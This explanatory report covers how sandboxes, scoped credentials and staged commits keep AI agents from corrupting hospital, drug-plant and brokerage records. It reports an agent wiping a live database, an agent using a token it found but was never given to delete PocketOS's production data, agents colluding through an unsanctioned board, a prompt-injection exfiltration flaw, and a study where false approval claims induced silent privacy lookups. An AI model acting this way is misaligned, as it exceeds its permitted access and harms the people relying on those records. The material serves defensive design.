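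An agent needs a route to the system that holds a live record in order to edit it. Suppose a hospital puts an agent in a micro-VM and adds the chart system to its allowlist. The agent enters a potassium result of 6.1 when the laboratory measured 4.1. The proxy forwards the request because it is addressed to an approved system. The wrong result will stay in the chart even if the hospital deletes the micro-VM.

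Some sandboxes can filter traffic more finely. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can limit web requests by type and destination page, so a hospital could let an agent fetch laboratory results but not submit them. To filter encrypted traffic this way, the sandbox has to decrypt it, and the programs inside must be set up to trust the sandbox's certificate. Rules for web requests do not cover direct connections to a database, which use a different kind of message. Once the hospital lets the agent submit results, this kind of filter does not check their values, so it treats 6.1 and 4.1 alike.

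An approved address can also allow more than the organisation intended. Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product depends on. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead the agent to send a user's other files out through that service. Anthropic fixed the flaw and now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because the agent gains every function available at that address. If a brokerage approves its ledger's address so that an agent can read balances, the same address may also accept transfers and corrections. The agent's credentials or the ledger itself must then restrict what the agent can do.

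The connection to the records may also bypass the sandbox. Agents often reach databases through MCP servers, small programs that offer the agent a set of tools. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with databases and other programs on the host. According to Anthropic's documentation, local MCP servers in Claude Code run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A drug plant could therefore keep an agent's code in a well-sealed virtual machine while an MCP server lets the agent change any batch record that the user can change.

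An organisation also cannot assume that agents in separate sandboxes will stay separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, examined how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. The attack was not part of their task.

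### Realistic records for testing

An organisation can avoid the live connection during testing by giving the agent a copy of the records. The copy has to be realistic, because many errors appear only with the untidy entries that build up over years of use. But copying real records does not remove the legal duties. For example, HIPAA's access limits and audit controls also apply to a sandbox that holds copied patient charts. A bad edit in the sandbox would not change the official chart, but a leak would expose the same patients. A hospital must also decide when it may delete the copy.

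One alternative is a masked copy, in which software removes or replaces identifying details. HIPAA's Privacy Rule stops applying to patient data that a hospital de-identifies by either of two methods. The hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and all parts of a patient's dates except the year, or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The second method may allow the hospital to keep more detail.

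Masking hides errors that depend on the missing details. If the hospital removes the dates, a test cannot show whether the agent places a corrected potassium result before or after the doctor's order. If it replaces every name with a random code, the test will not reveal that the agent confuses two patients who are both called Maria Garcia. Shifting all of one patient's dates by the same number of days preserves the order of events, but it can still hide a fault that occurs only on the autumn night when the clocks go back and 1:30 happens twice.

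A synthetic copy contains invented records, so it generally avoids the privacy duties, provided the software that generated it did not reproduce real people's data. It is also the best choice for testing limits, because a tester can include as many borderline results as needed. For example, a tester can add a batch with a tablet strength of 94.9 percent even if the plant has no recent batch with that result.

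Synthetic records can miss cases that occur in real ones because they contain only what their designer, or the data used to train the generator, included. A designer may not think of a batch that stopped during a power cut and resumed on another machine, or a correction that someone later corrected. At a brokerage, the missing case might be a share split that changes thousands of balances overnight. The risk is greater if the agent writes the records used to check its own code, just as it is if the agent writes the tests.

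A read-only copy keeps the real values, including the odd ones, but the agent cannot change them. It suits work such as finding batch weights that do not match the balance printouts. Anthropic says that organisations can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can write to the live system. But the copy still exposes real records to the agent, and testing on it cannot reveal errors that occur on saving, such as replacing an old value instead of adding a correction, or overwriting an entry a colleague made a minute earlier.

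An organisation could test saving on real values by putting a temporary writable layer over the copy, as Tracekit Box does for code. The agent's edits would go onto this layer, which the organisation would discard afterwards. This would reveal an overwritten value, but not the effects on connected systems. In a live hospital, a changed result may trigger an alert to a doctor, while a copy normally has no alerts attached. Most organisations would do well to test saving and borderline values on synthetic records first, and to use copies of real records only for the oddities that synthetic records miss.

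### The July 2026 database wipe

Test copies protect the live system only if the agent uses them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) summarises a developer's account of how a coding agent erased a live database in July 2026. The developer had given Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 access to the production database of a personal project so that it could repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of that structure. To make the comparison, Prisma empties and rebuilds a scratch database. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead of a scratch one, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

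Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian press report, adds that the wipe came within ten minutes and removed users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then began to rebuild the database from outdated instructions, which left out two of the tables. The agent noticed the damage a few minutes later and told the developer that it was at fault. Backups and other sources supplied most of the missing content, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site.

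The design of such tools is partly responsible. Prisma acknowledges that when older versions of its software could not manage the state of a database, they suggested a different command that wipes the database completely. That command was meant for development, where starting again does little harm, but an agent that follows a tool's suggestions could run it against live records.

Agents from more than one developer make the same underlying mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistaking a shared resource for a test one among the main causes of dangerous actions by agents. The company's internal incident log includes attempts to change the structure of a production database.

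A sandbox around the agent's commands that allowed the connection to the live database would not have saved the developer's data. But the same command would have done little harm if the agent had known only the address of a test database and had no password for the live one. Antipov recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default, and confirmation before any command that deletes data or changes its structure.

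In a regulated system, a wipe like this could also destroy the audit trail, but it would at least be obvious. If an agent mistook a hospital's live system for the test one and added fifty invented patients, nothing would break, and staff might not notice for weeks. By then, a real patient's result might be in one of the false charts, so staff could not simply delete them.

### Fewer prompts, more upkeep

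Sandboxing can reduce how often people have to approve an agent's actions. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that it had cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent in internal use. Prompts fell because commands that stayed within the sandbox's limits could run without approval. The figure doesn't measure whether the agent made fewer mistakes, and it comes from programmers, who do much of their work in a single folder. The reduction would probably be smaller for an agent that reconciles accounts across several live systems, because more of its actions would cross the sandbox's boundary.

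*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports a benchmark in which adding an operating-system sandbox to an approval gate cut successful harmful actions from 30.8 percent to 7.7 percent. The combined system also refused 11.1 percent of harmless tasks.

Refusals like these create work for whoever maintains the sandbox. In its later post on auto mode, Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because staff must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. Maiti found that allowlists also need regular updates because outside services change their network addresses. Over time, the company's agents had also come to run with different software versions and security controls on different machines, so a fix on one machine did not protect the others.

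Staff may respond to this work by making exceptions. Claude Code lets users list commands that always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that a broad entry exposes everything the named tool can do, and recommends instead giving the tool access to one more folder or address when that is enough. By default, the agent can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn this off, but staff then need another way to run each legitimate tool that the sandbox blocks.

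## How narrowly can an agent's credentials be scoped?

Once a sandbox lets an agent reach live records, the agent's credentials determine what it can do there. A credential might let it read a single patient's laboratory results for five minutes, or change every chart in the hospital until someone cancels the credential. Before acting on a request, the chart system must check who sent it (authentication) and whether the sender may do what it asks (authorization).

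*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can prove its identity. Each agent has a unique identifier that looks like a web address. When the agent starts, a separate service checks evidence such as which machine and software it runs on, and issues a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The agent proves its identity by signing messages with the key, which it never has to share. The credential expires quickly, and the service renews it automatically.

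Many organisations use an API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, often for months, and the key does not show who is using it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. They also require that the language model never access the agent's credentials. The ordinary software around the model attaches them to its tool calls, so malicious instructions hidden in a chart cannot make the model reveal them.

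### An OAuth grant from request to expiry

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without their password. For example, a nurse might ask an agent to enter a potassium result in a patient's chart.

1. The agent sends the nurse's browser to the hospital's authorization server, the program that issues permissions. The request lists the scopes the agent wants. A scope is a label for a permission, such as adding laboratory results.
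2. The nurse signs in to the server and approves the request. The server sends the agent a short-lived code.
3. The agent returns the code and proves its own identity with its credential. In exchange, the server issues an access token.
4. The agent's software attaches the token to its request to the chart system. The token names the agent, the nurse, the system that should accept it and the approved scopes. The chart system checks these details, applies any rules of its own and saves the result.
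5. The token expires, perhaps after ten minutes, and the chart system refuses any later request that uses it.

Some authorization servers issue a refresh token along with the access token. The agent can use the refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the nurse again, so a hospital that wants access to end with the task has to limit both tokens.

Cancelling a token early is harder than letting it expire. The chart system can verify a signed token without contacting the authorization server, so it may keep accepting one that the server has already cancelled. To prevent this, the chart system can check each token with the server or subscribe to cancellation notices. Even a prompt cancellation only stops further requests.

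### Acting for a person and acting alone

When a nurse delegates a task to an agent, the chart system can refuse any action she could not take herself, and the token can limit the agent to far fewer actions than she is allowed. The audit trail can record both the nurse's name and the agent's. Delegation works less well for a brokerage agent that reconciles accounts at two in the morning, when nobody is there to sign in.

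An agent can obtain a token in its own name by proving its identity to the authorization server, which issues the permissions the broker set in advance. The token names only the agent, so the broker has to record separately who is responsible for the agent. These permissions also tend to last longer because they do not depend on anyone's shift or employment.

A grant that a signed-in person approves and one that an agent obtains for itself support different claims about oversight. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. Under that policy, only the first kind of grant can count as approval.

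Shared accounts make it harder to trace a change to a particular agent. Suppose four agents at a drug plant all use an account called batch-ai, and one of them changes a recorded weight from 12.5 to 15.2 kilograms. The audit trail shows that batch-ai made the change at 14:02. If two of the agents were working at that minute, the plant may be unable to tell which one made the change or who asked for it. Suspending the account to stop the faulty agent would also stop the other three. The draft Annex 11 would rule out such an account.

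Sharing credentials is tempting because companies have so many accounts to manage. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that machine identities, which include agents, service accounts and API tokens, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1.

Separate identifiers help only if they stay unambiguous for as long as the record exists. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an Anthropic engineer, covers platforms that run many agents for each customer and gives every agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. An inspector who finds the identifier in a seven-year-old batch record could then be sure that it refers to one agent. The plant would still need its own record of what that agent was and who ran it.

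### Delegation from one agent to another

An agent often passes part of its work to another agent. The nurse might ask a planning agent to update a chart, and that agent might ask a data-entry agent to add the results. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing authorization systems usually check only one member of this chain, typically the most recent caller. The chart system would then check the data-entry agent's permissions without taking the nurse into account.

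Tallam proposes that authority should shrink at each step. If C₁ is the set of permissions the nurse holds, C₂ the planning agent's set and so on, the last agent in the chain has only the permissions that appear in every set:

A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Suppose the nurse can read results, enter results and sign notes. The planning agent can read and enter results. The data-entry agent can enter results and, for other work, edit appointments. When it acts for the nurse through this chain, the data-entry agent can only enter results. It cannot edit appointments, because neither the nurse nor the planning agent had that permission to give.

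In Tallam's tests, the authorization system narrowed permissions correctly in every trial. The tests did not include a live agent, so they show that the narrowing rule can be computed reliably, but not how well agents work under it. The rule also does not prevent an agent from combining permitted actions in harmful ways. For example, an agent allowed to read charts and send messages can send out a chart. To stop this, the authorization system has to track what the agent has already read.

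### What the draft standards cover

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on both identity and delegation for agents. One of its working groups adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and is developing it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, where AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System. The July 2026 version combines existing standards, including OAuth, and defines no new protocol.

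Under that version, every agent must have exactly one primary identifier and a credential that expires. When an agent acts for a person, the access token carries both identities, and the audit log has to record both. A tool that calls another service should exchange the agent's token for a new one instead of passing it on. For calls between the parts of one system, the draft describes transaction tokens, each of which works for a single transaction. Someone who steals one from a log file cannot use it to authorize a different transfer or a larger amount.

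As Zhao notes, the adopted version also says that an on-screen confirmation is not authorization by itself, and that the agent must obtain a matching grant from the authorization server. AIMS is a working draft, so it creates no legal duty, and it leaves each organisation to write its own access policy. It therefore explains how to carry a narrow permission from one system to another, but not how narrow the permission should be.

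The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it asks basic questions, including whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or change with each task. According to the description of the Identiverse conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate the technology.

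In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which are not specific to agents. It has also started a series of blog posts on agent identity. In the first post, *Back to the Future*, published in August, Fisher (2026) argues for a strong identity foundation. NIST's latest contribution, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), was published on 27 October and covers the design of the systems that manage these identities.

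### Four levels of scope

An organisation can narrow a permission at four levels. The table applies them to the potassium task, and each row adds a limit to those in the rows above.

| Level | What the organisation limits | Permission for the potassium task | Mistake still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Where the token works | The chart system, but not the pharmacy system | Deleting a note from any chart |
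| Operation | What the agent can do there | Adding entries, but not changing or deleting them | Adding the result to the wrong patient's chart |
| Record | Which records it can do this to | Laboratory results for one patient | Entering the result with the wrong sample time |
| Field | Which parts of the record it can fill in | The value only | Entering 6.1 instead of 4.1 |

Access tokens usually limit which systems an agent can reach and which operations it can perform. Database software can limit which rows and columns each account sees. Maiti identifies missing row and column limits as a risk for agents that query clinical databases, but none of the four layers in the design adds them.

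Even a permission limited to one field does not check the value the agent enters. The hospital could replace the agent's general write access with a tool that takes only a sample number from the agent and copies the result from the laboratory system. This would prevent the agent from mistyping 4.1 as 6.1, though it could still choose the wrong sample.

### Health-record scopes

Health care has a standard vocabulary for scopes. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, divides a chart into types of record, such as Patient, Observation and MedicationRequest. SMART on FHIR adds rules for granting access to these records through OAuth.

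A typical SMART scope is `patient/Observation.rs`. The first part limits access to one patient, the second names the type of record, and the letters `rs` allow reading and searching. Other letters allow the program to create, update or delete records. A scope that starts with `user/` covers the records the signed-in user can see, and one that starts with `system/` is for programs that act without a signed-in user.

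These scopes cover the system, operation and record levels fairly well, but they are often broader than the task. An Observation can be a laboratory result, a blood pressure or a note that the patient smokes, so an agent with permission to create Observations for the potassium task could also enter a blood pressure. Version 2 of the standard lets a hospital add filters, such as one that allows only laboratory results, but the hospital's software may not support the filter it needs.

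No standard scope limits an agent to a single field. For example, an agent that estimates how well a patient's kidneys work needs the patient's age and sex. Both are in the Patient record, which also holds the name, address and telephone number. The scope `patient/Patient.r` lets the agent read all of them. To withhold the rest, the hospital would need an additional service that returns only the age and sex.

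Corrections raise a similar problem, because the permission an agent needs to mark the 6.1 as an error also lets it change the date, the unit or the value. The agent needs permission to update an Observation, and an ordinary FHIR update sends a complete new version of the record. The hospital's server setup determines whether the earlier version stays available. SMART scopes do not distinguish a proper correction from an overwrite, so the chart system has to enforce the difference.

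The `system/` scopes need the most caution because they are not tied to one patient. An agent that checks results overnight might hold `system/Observation.rs`. Unless the hospital adds its own limits, the agent can read Observations for every patient on the server, even if it has only twelve results to check.

### HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule and silent access

HIPAA's Privacy Rule generally requires a hospital to limit its use and disclosure of patient information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The rule exempts disclosures to health-care providers, and requests by them, for treatment. For its own workforce, the hospital decides in advance which roles need which kinds of information and does not have to review each lookup. The access policy could therefore allow an agent with a nurse's role to read a patient's address even when the agent doesn't need it.

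In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) measured how often medical agents make lookups that aren't necessary for the task. They describe the necessity requirement as a stricter rule that a hospital could adopt for agents, not as a legal test.

The researchers created 100 synthetic patients and marked their names, addresses and other identifiers so that software could recognise them in an answer. Each agent had one tool that returned ten identifying details and two that returned clinical information without them. Five tasks, such as staging kidney disease, did not require the identifiers, while four others, such as finding a medical record number, did.

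The researchers varied both the system prompt, which sets an agent's general rules, and the user's request. The system prompts ranged from encouragement to use every tool to a strict privacy policy. The request came in seven forms, including a plain version and versions with claims of urgency, instructions to ignore privacy limits, or claims that someone had already approved every tool call. The researchers ran 374,000 trials in total on five models.

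The researchers counted it as silent access when an agent looked up identifiers it did not need and then left them out of its answer. A reviewer who read only the answer would not know about the lookup. The table covers the five tasks that did not require identifiers and excludes trials whose system prompt encouraged the agent to use every tool.

| Model | Trials with an unnecessary lookup | Trials with silent access |
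|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4 percent | 10.4 percent |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8 percent | 9.8 percent |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5 percent | 5.5 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | About 0.2 percent | About 0.2 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 percent | 0 percent |

These averages depend heavily on how the user phrased the request. The three models with the highest rates made an unnecessary lookup in 0.3 to 1.3 percent of trials when the request was plain, and in 43 to 76 percent when the user falsely claimed prior approval. A hospital whose staff make ordinary requests would probably see rates much closer to the lower range.

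Privacy instructions reduced unnecessary lookups but did not eliminate them. Under the strictest policy, the same three models still made unnecessary lookups in 1.3 to 6.7 percent of trials. All the remaining silent access came from requests that included an attempt to override the policy or a claim of approval. Instructions could also make an agent too cautious. Claude Opus 4.8 never made an unnecessary lookup, but under a milder instruction it skipped 15.4 percent of the lookups its tasks required.

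Lee and colleagues then tested a check that runs before each tool call, using 5,188 lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy, of which 1,356 were unnecessary. When DeepSeek reviewed its own proposals, it let through 0.9 percent of the unnecessary lookups and blocked 1.3 percent of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8, as reviewer, let through none of the unnecessary ones and blocked 0.6 percent of the necessary ones. A fixed rule that allowed the tool only for tasks labelled as needing identifiers made no errors.

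The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule used the researchers' own labels and the two models were given the criterion the researchers had used to assign those labels. Still, the rule works as a narrow scope would. If the hospital knows that an agent's task is to stage kidney disease, it can leave the identifier tool out of the agent's permissions, and a false claim of approval won't let the agent use it.

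Real charts would be harder because a doctor's note often mixes identifiers with clinical facts, which the experiment kept in separate tools. The researchers assigned the labels without asking clinicians to check them, and ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only once, with one set of phrasings. They also did not test malicious instructions hidden in a patient's record. The study measured only reading, so it gives no rate for unnecessary edits.

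### Keys that agents can find

A narrowly scoped token does little to limit an agent's access if the agent can also find a broader one. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti also reports a March 2026 audit of the health technology company's nine agents. One agent's start-up file held 12 API keys, including credentials for the company's code repository and its AI model service. On two machines, any program could read the configuration file that stored the agent's credentials. Another machine had an exposed key for the model service.

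The company used another AI agent to run the audit. It removed the exposed keys from the start-up files and restricted access to the configuration files on the same day. Six of the nine machines had no significant findings. Some less severe problems remained, including a file with tokens in an agent's workspace. The clean-up kept backups of the start-up files. Maiti does not report that the company replaced the keys, and unless it did, anyone who had copied them could still use them.

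Maiti's longer-term answer is a credential proxy, a separate program that holds the keys. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which adds the right key and forwards the request, so the agent never has a key to leak. This follows the same principle as the IETF draft. But the proxy does not narrow what the key allows. If the key allows changes to every chart and the proxy forwards them, an agent that follows malicious instructions can still make those changes.

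The audit found exposed keys, but the results give little evidence of how well the proxy works. Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps run from 3 February to 11 March, and he still calls the design with the proxy a "migration target". The auditing agent also needed remote access to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable agent to attack.

In April 2026, an AI agent used a key that nobody had given it to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Press reports disagree about the credential involved. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent, the coding tool Cursor running a Claude model, ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an API token that would let it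 do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The token could also delete storage volumes, and the volume the agent deleted held the live database. Its backups were deleted too, because Railway kept them in the same place. Railway later recovered the data.

The deletion at PocketOS would have been prevented if the token had allowed only changes to domains (an operation-level scope) or had worked only in the test environment (a system-level scope). Narrowing only the credentials that the company meant the agent to use would not have been enough, so an organisation has to find and limit every credential that its agents can reach. In the database wipe of July 2026, by contrast, the developer had deliberately given the agent access to the live database.

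### Issuing permissions for one task

The main objection to narrow scopes is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. Suppose a drug plant asks an agent to find out why a batch produced fewer tablets than expected. The agent starts with the recorded weights, which point to a faulty balance, so it needs the balance's calibration records and then the maintenance log. A token limited to the batch record wouldn't let it open either one. If this happens often, staff will probably give the agent access to everything.

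An organization can issue permissions as the task requires them. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe just-in-time provisioning, in which an agent receives access for a specific task and loses it when the task ends. They call the goal "zero standing privilege", meaning the agent holds no access between tasks. The plant's agent could start with permission to read the batch record, then request access to the calibration records when it needs them. If it later proposed a correction, the plant could issue a token for that one entry.

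This reply works only if something other than the agent decides whether the request is justified. If the authorization server approves every request automatically, the agent effectively has broad access, and the plant gains only a better log of that access. In the IETF draft, Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the task into permissions, but they leave the method out of the specification.

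A fixed rule can decide what an agent can access when the organisation knows the type of task, as in the silent-access study. This suits routine work such as entering laboratory results. In an investigation, the agent's access needs emerge along the way, so a second model or a person has to judge each request. A second model will sometimes block access that the agent needs. Lee and colleagues recommend providing a way to override a refusal and recording who used it, because people may otherwise look for ways around the control.

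A person can judge unusual requests, but the authorization server should ask that person directly rather than accept the agent's word that the user agreed. The silent-access study shows how easily a false claim of approval can sway an agent. The IETF draft describes one method, in which the server sends a notification to the user's phone. According to the draft, the underlying protocol does not fit well when confirmation is needed in the middle of a task.

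Read and write access can also follow different policies. The plant could let its agent read production records broadly during an investigation, since an unnecessary look at a maintenance log does little harm. It could then require a separate, short-lived permission for each correction, because the agent can now identify the exact record to change. A hospital has less room to allow broad read access, since reading a chart without a reason is itself a privacy problem.

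## How does a proposed change get from the sandbox into the official record?

A sandbox keeps both an agent's mistakes and its good work out of the official record. Staging is a process for moving the good work into the record. The agent writes a proposal, automatic checks test it, and an authorised person accepts or rejects it. If the person accepts it, a separate program, called the committer here, makes the edit with its own credential, so the agent needs permission only to read records and submit proposals.

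GitHub, which hosts software projects, uses this design for agents that work on its customers' code. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent requests actions in a fixed format, and separate jobs with their own permissions carry out the requests that the customer allows. The agent runs in a read-only job, which must finish before the jobs that make changes can start. If instructions hidden in a file took over the agent, it still could not change the code directly.

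Suppose a drug plant tests its tablets for an impurity, with a limit of 0.50 milligrams per gram. Each tablet weighs half a gram. A new instrument reports milligrams per tablet, but the program that imports its results labels them as milligrams per gram. When the instrument measures 0.20 milligrams in a tablet, the laboratory system stores 0.20 milligrams per gram, when the true figure is 0.40. An agent compares the instrument's files with the system and finds 240 results with this error. The plant has to fix the import program to prevent more errors and, by a separate route, correct the stored results.

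### The route for a software edit

1. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of the code that leaves the main version untouched. It changes the import program to convert each result to milligrams per gram.
2. Automatic tests run on the branch. One supplies 0.25 milligrams per tablet and expects 0.50 milligrams per gram, which is within the limit. Another supplies 0.26 and expects the batch to fail.
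3. The agent opens a pull request, which shows a reviewer every changed line and asks to merge the branch into the main code. GitHub recommends this route for code changes by agents.
4. Once the reviewer accepts, a release program builds a numbered version from the main code and installs it on a copy of the live system.
5. The plant repeats the validation tests that the change affects, on that exact version. If they pass, it installs the version on the live system.

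GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the principle as separating "open-ended authoring from governed execution". The agent can try anything on its branch, but everything after that follows fixed steps.

A change can pass every test on its own branch and still cause an error after the merge. Suppose a second agent notices that the plant's reports show half the true impurity, and changes the reporting program to double each figure. Either repair works alone, but with both installed, a true impurity of 0.40 appears as 0.80. The agents edited different files, so a tool that looks only for overlapping edits finds no conflict. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) calls this write skew, and gives the example of one agent deleting a definition that nothing uses while another agent starts to use it. To catch such cases, the plant has to rerun the tests on the merged code.

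### The route for a data edit

To correct the 240 stored results, the agent starts from a snapshot, a fixed view of the database at one moment. When the agent reads a result, the software that runs the agent records that result's version number.

For each result, the agent then submits a proposed change with the current value, the new value, the reason and the instrument file that supports it. A reviewer can check "replace 0.20 with 0.40" against the file. A script that rewrites every row matching some condition would be much harder to judge.

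Rule checks run before the reviewer sees anything. Here, a program can confirm that each new value is twice the old one, that the instrument file contains the original reading, that the product's tablets weigh half a gram and that no other field changes. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar rules for a tax agent, including one that every expense the agent records must come from a real receipt.

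Fixed rules suit this job better than a second language model. Ang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether database queries broke a trivial rule, such as a requirement that an average stay below 30. The models' F1 score, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, was only 0.4 out of 1. The test covered 13 queries, and newer models may do better, but a database can calculate an average exactly. When the researchers built their rules into five database systems, the rules added almost no time.

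*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) applies the same kind of check to a lakehouse, a large data store that combines cheap file storage with database-style tables. The agent writes to a branch of the data, and a function written by the data's owner must return true before anything can merge into the main version. The owner can also withhold the agent's permission to merge, so that a person must review the change. In the demonstration, agents tried to repair a data-processing job broken by a software mismatch. Some models failed, including GPT-5-mini, but production data was unaffected. The demonstration covered only one scenario, and both researchers work for Bauplan Labs, which makes the lakehouse.

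Some edits must take effect together. If an agent moves a trade from account A to account B, a failure halfway could leave the trade in both accounts or in neither. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025), a later paper from the same company, describes an atomic merge, which publishes either all the changes on a branch or none of them. The 240 corrections don't depend on one another, so the plant can commit some and hold back the rest.

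### Branching a database

An agent can try out a large change on a branch of the database, a writable version that shares all unchanged data with the original. An ordinary database transaction also lets a program make changes and then cancel them, but transactions are meant to be short, and a staged change may wait hours for a reviewer.

*Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that branches a 100-gigabyte table in 0.2 seconds, because it copies only a description of where the data is. A full copy took almost two minutes. After 1,000 rows had changed, the system listed the differences in 0.19 seconds, while an equivalent SQL query took over five minutes.

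To merge a branch, Git4Data compares the original snapshot, the branch and the live table. If only one side has changed a row, the merge keeps that change. If both have changed it in different ways, the outcome depends on the user's chosen policy: FAIL cancels the merge, SKIP keeps the live row, and ACCEPT replaces the live row with the branch's version. ACCEPT is dangerous for regulated records because it may overwrite a person's later correction to the live row.

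Agents use branches far more heavily than people do. At the database company Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as humans and rolled back 50 times as often, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025). In *BranchBench* (2026), a benchmark by Ang, Durand and colleagues, none of the existing products tested could complete all five agent workloads within two hours. Neon was slow to create and switch branches, while reads in its rival Dolt became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Git4Data, published five months later, ran workloads from the benchmark up to ten times faster than Dolt.

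These limits matter for an agent that explores hundreds of alternatives, but a correction job needs only one branch. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that many live systems, including production databases, cannot be forked, which is the larger obstacle for regulated organisations. A plant whose laboratory software has no branching feature can keep the 240 proposals in a separate table and test them on a copy.

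### Stale proposals and version checks

The reviewer may not reach the proposals until the afternoon, and people keep working in the meantime. Suppose an analyst repeats one of the tests at eleven and records 0.44. A commit at two o'clock, based on the nine o'clock snapshot, would replace her result with 0.40, which database engineers call a lost update.

FHIR, the health-data standard published by the organisation HL7, offers version-aware updates, which prevent a program from overwriting changes made since it read a record. When the program reads the record, the server also returns a version identifier, such as 23, in a header called ETag. The program sends that identifier back in an If-Match header with its update. If the record is still at version 23, the server saves the update as a new version. Otherwise, it refuses the update and returns the error "412 Precondition Failed".

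Hospitals cannot assume that their servers check a record's version before updating it. HL7 recommends version support but does not require it, because many systems in use cannot easily add it. Each server declares whether it supports versions and, if so, whether it also supports version-aware updates. A server may also require an If-Match header on every update. The NHS requires this header in *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API*, its guidance for connecting to its national Spine system.

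The version number has to stay with the proposal from the snapshot to the commit. In 2018, a developer using the name dennispatterson pointed out in *docs / Issue #452* that suggested updates in CDS Hooks, a standard for showing clinicians suggestions inside a chart, had no place for a version condition. The record could therefore change before the clinician accepted the suggestion. A committer can create the same gap by looking up the latest version just before it writes, because the check would then always pass.

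The version number should also come from the software that read the record, because a language model may copy it wrongly. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, replayed 3,456 proposals from three small models against a database in which other changes could occur before the commit. Unsafe edits got through in 4.9 percent of decisions when the check used the version number in the model's proposal, and in none when it used the number recorded by the software. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7 percent of its proposals. Sometimes the record had since advanced to that number, so the check passed even though the model had read an older version.

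Version checks also block edits that would have been safe. Zheng and colleagues compared them with predicate checks, which test only the facts that make an edit safe, such as whether an approval is still in force. In 1,600 trials where the intervening change was harmless, the version check blocked 80 percent of edits and the predicate check blocked none. The researchers chose which harmless changes to include, so version checks could block a much smaller share of safe edits in a working laboratory.

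For regulated records, the stricter check is usually worth the extra rejections, because the reviewer accepted a change to a particular version of the record. If that version is no longer current, someone should review the change again. The plant can also add a predicate check for facts that the version number doesn't cover.

### Committing the 240 corrections

At two o'clock, the reviewer accepts all 240 proposals. The committer processes them one at a time, adding a correcting entry only if the plant has not released the batch and the result is still at the version in the snapshot. It writes 225 corrections, rejects 12 proposals because people have edited the results since nine o'clock, and sends 3 to investigation because the plant has already released their batches.

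The table shows one of the 225.

| Part of result R-1187 | Before the commit | After the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Value on screen | 0.20 mg/g | 0.40 mg/g, with a link to the earlier value |
| Original entry, version 1 | 0.20 mg/g, imported on Friday at 16:12 | The same |
| Correcting entry, version 2 | None | Replaces 0.20 mg/g with 0.40 mg/g. Reason: the import program labelled milligrams per tablet as milligrams per gram, and each tablet weighs 0.5 g. Evidence: instrument file 0412-07. Agent lab-7 proposed the change, D. Okafor accepted it on Monday at 14:00, and the committer saved it at 14:06 |

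A change can pass the committer's checks even if the batch fails its quality test. A stored result of 0.30 becomes 0.60, which is over the limit, and the plant has to resolve that before deciding whether to release the batch.

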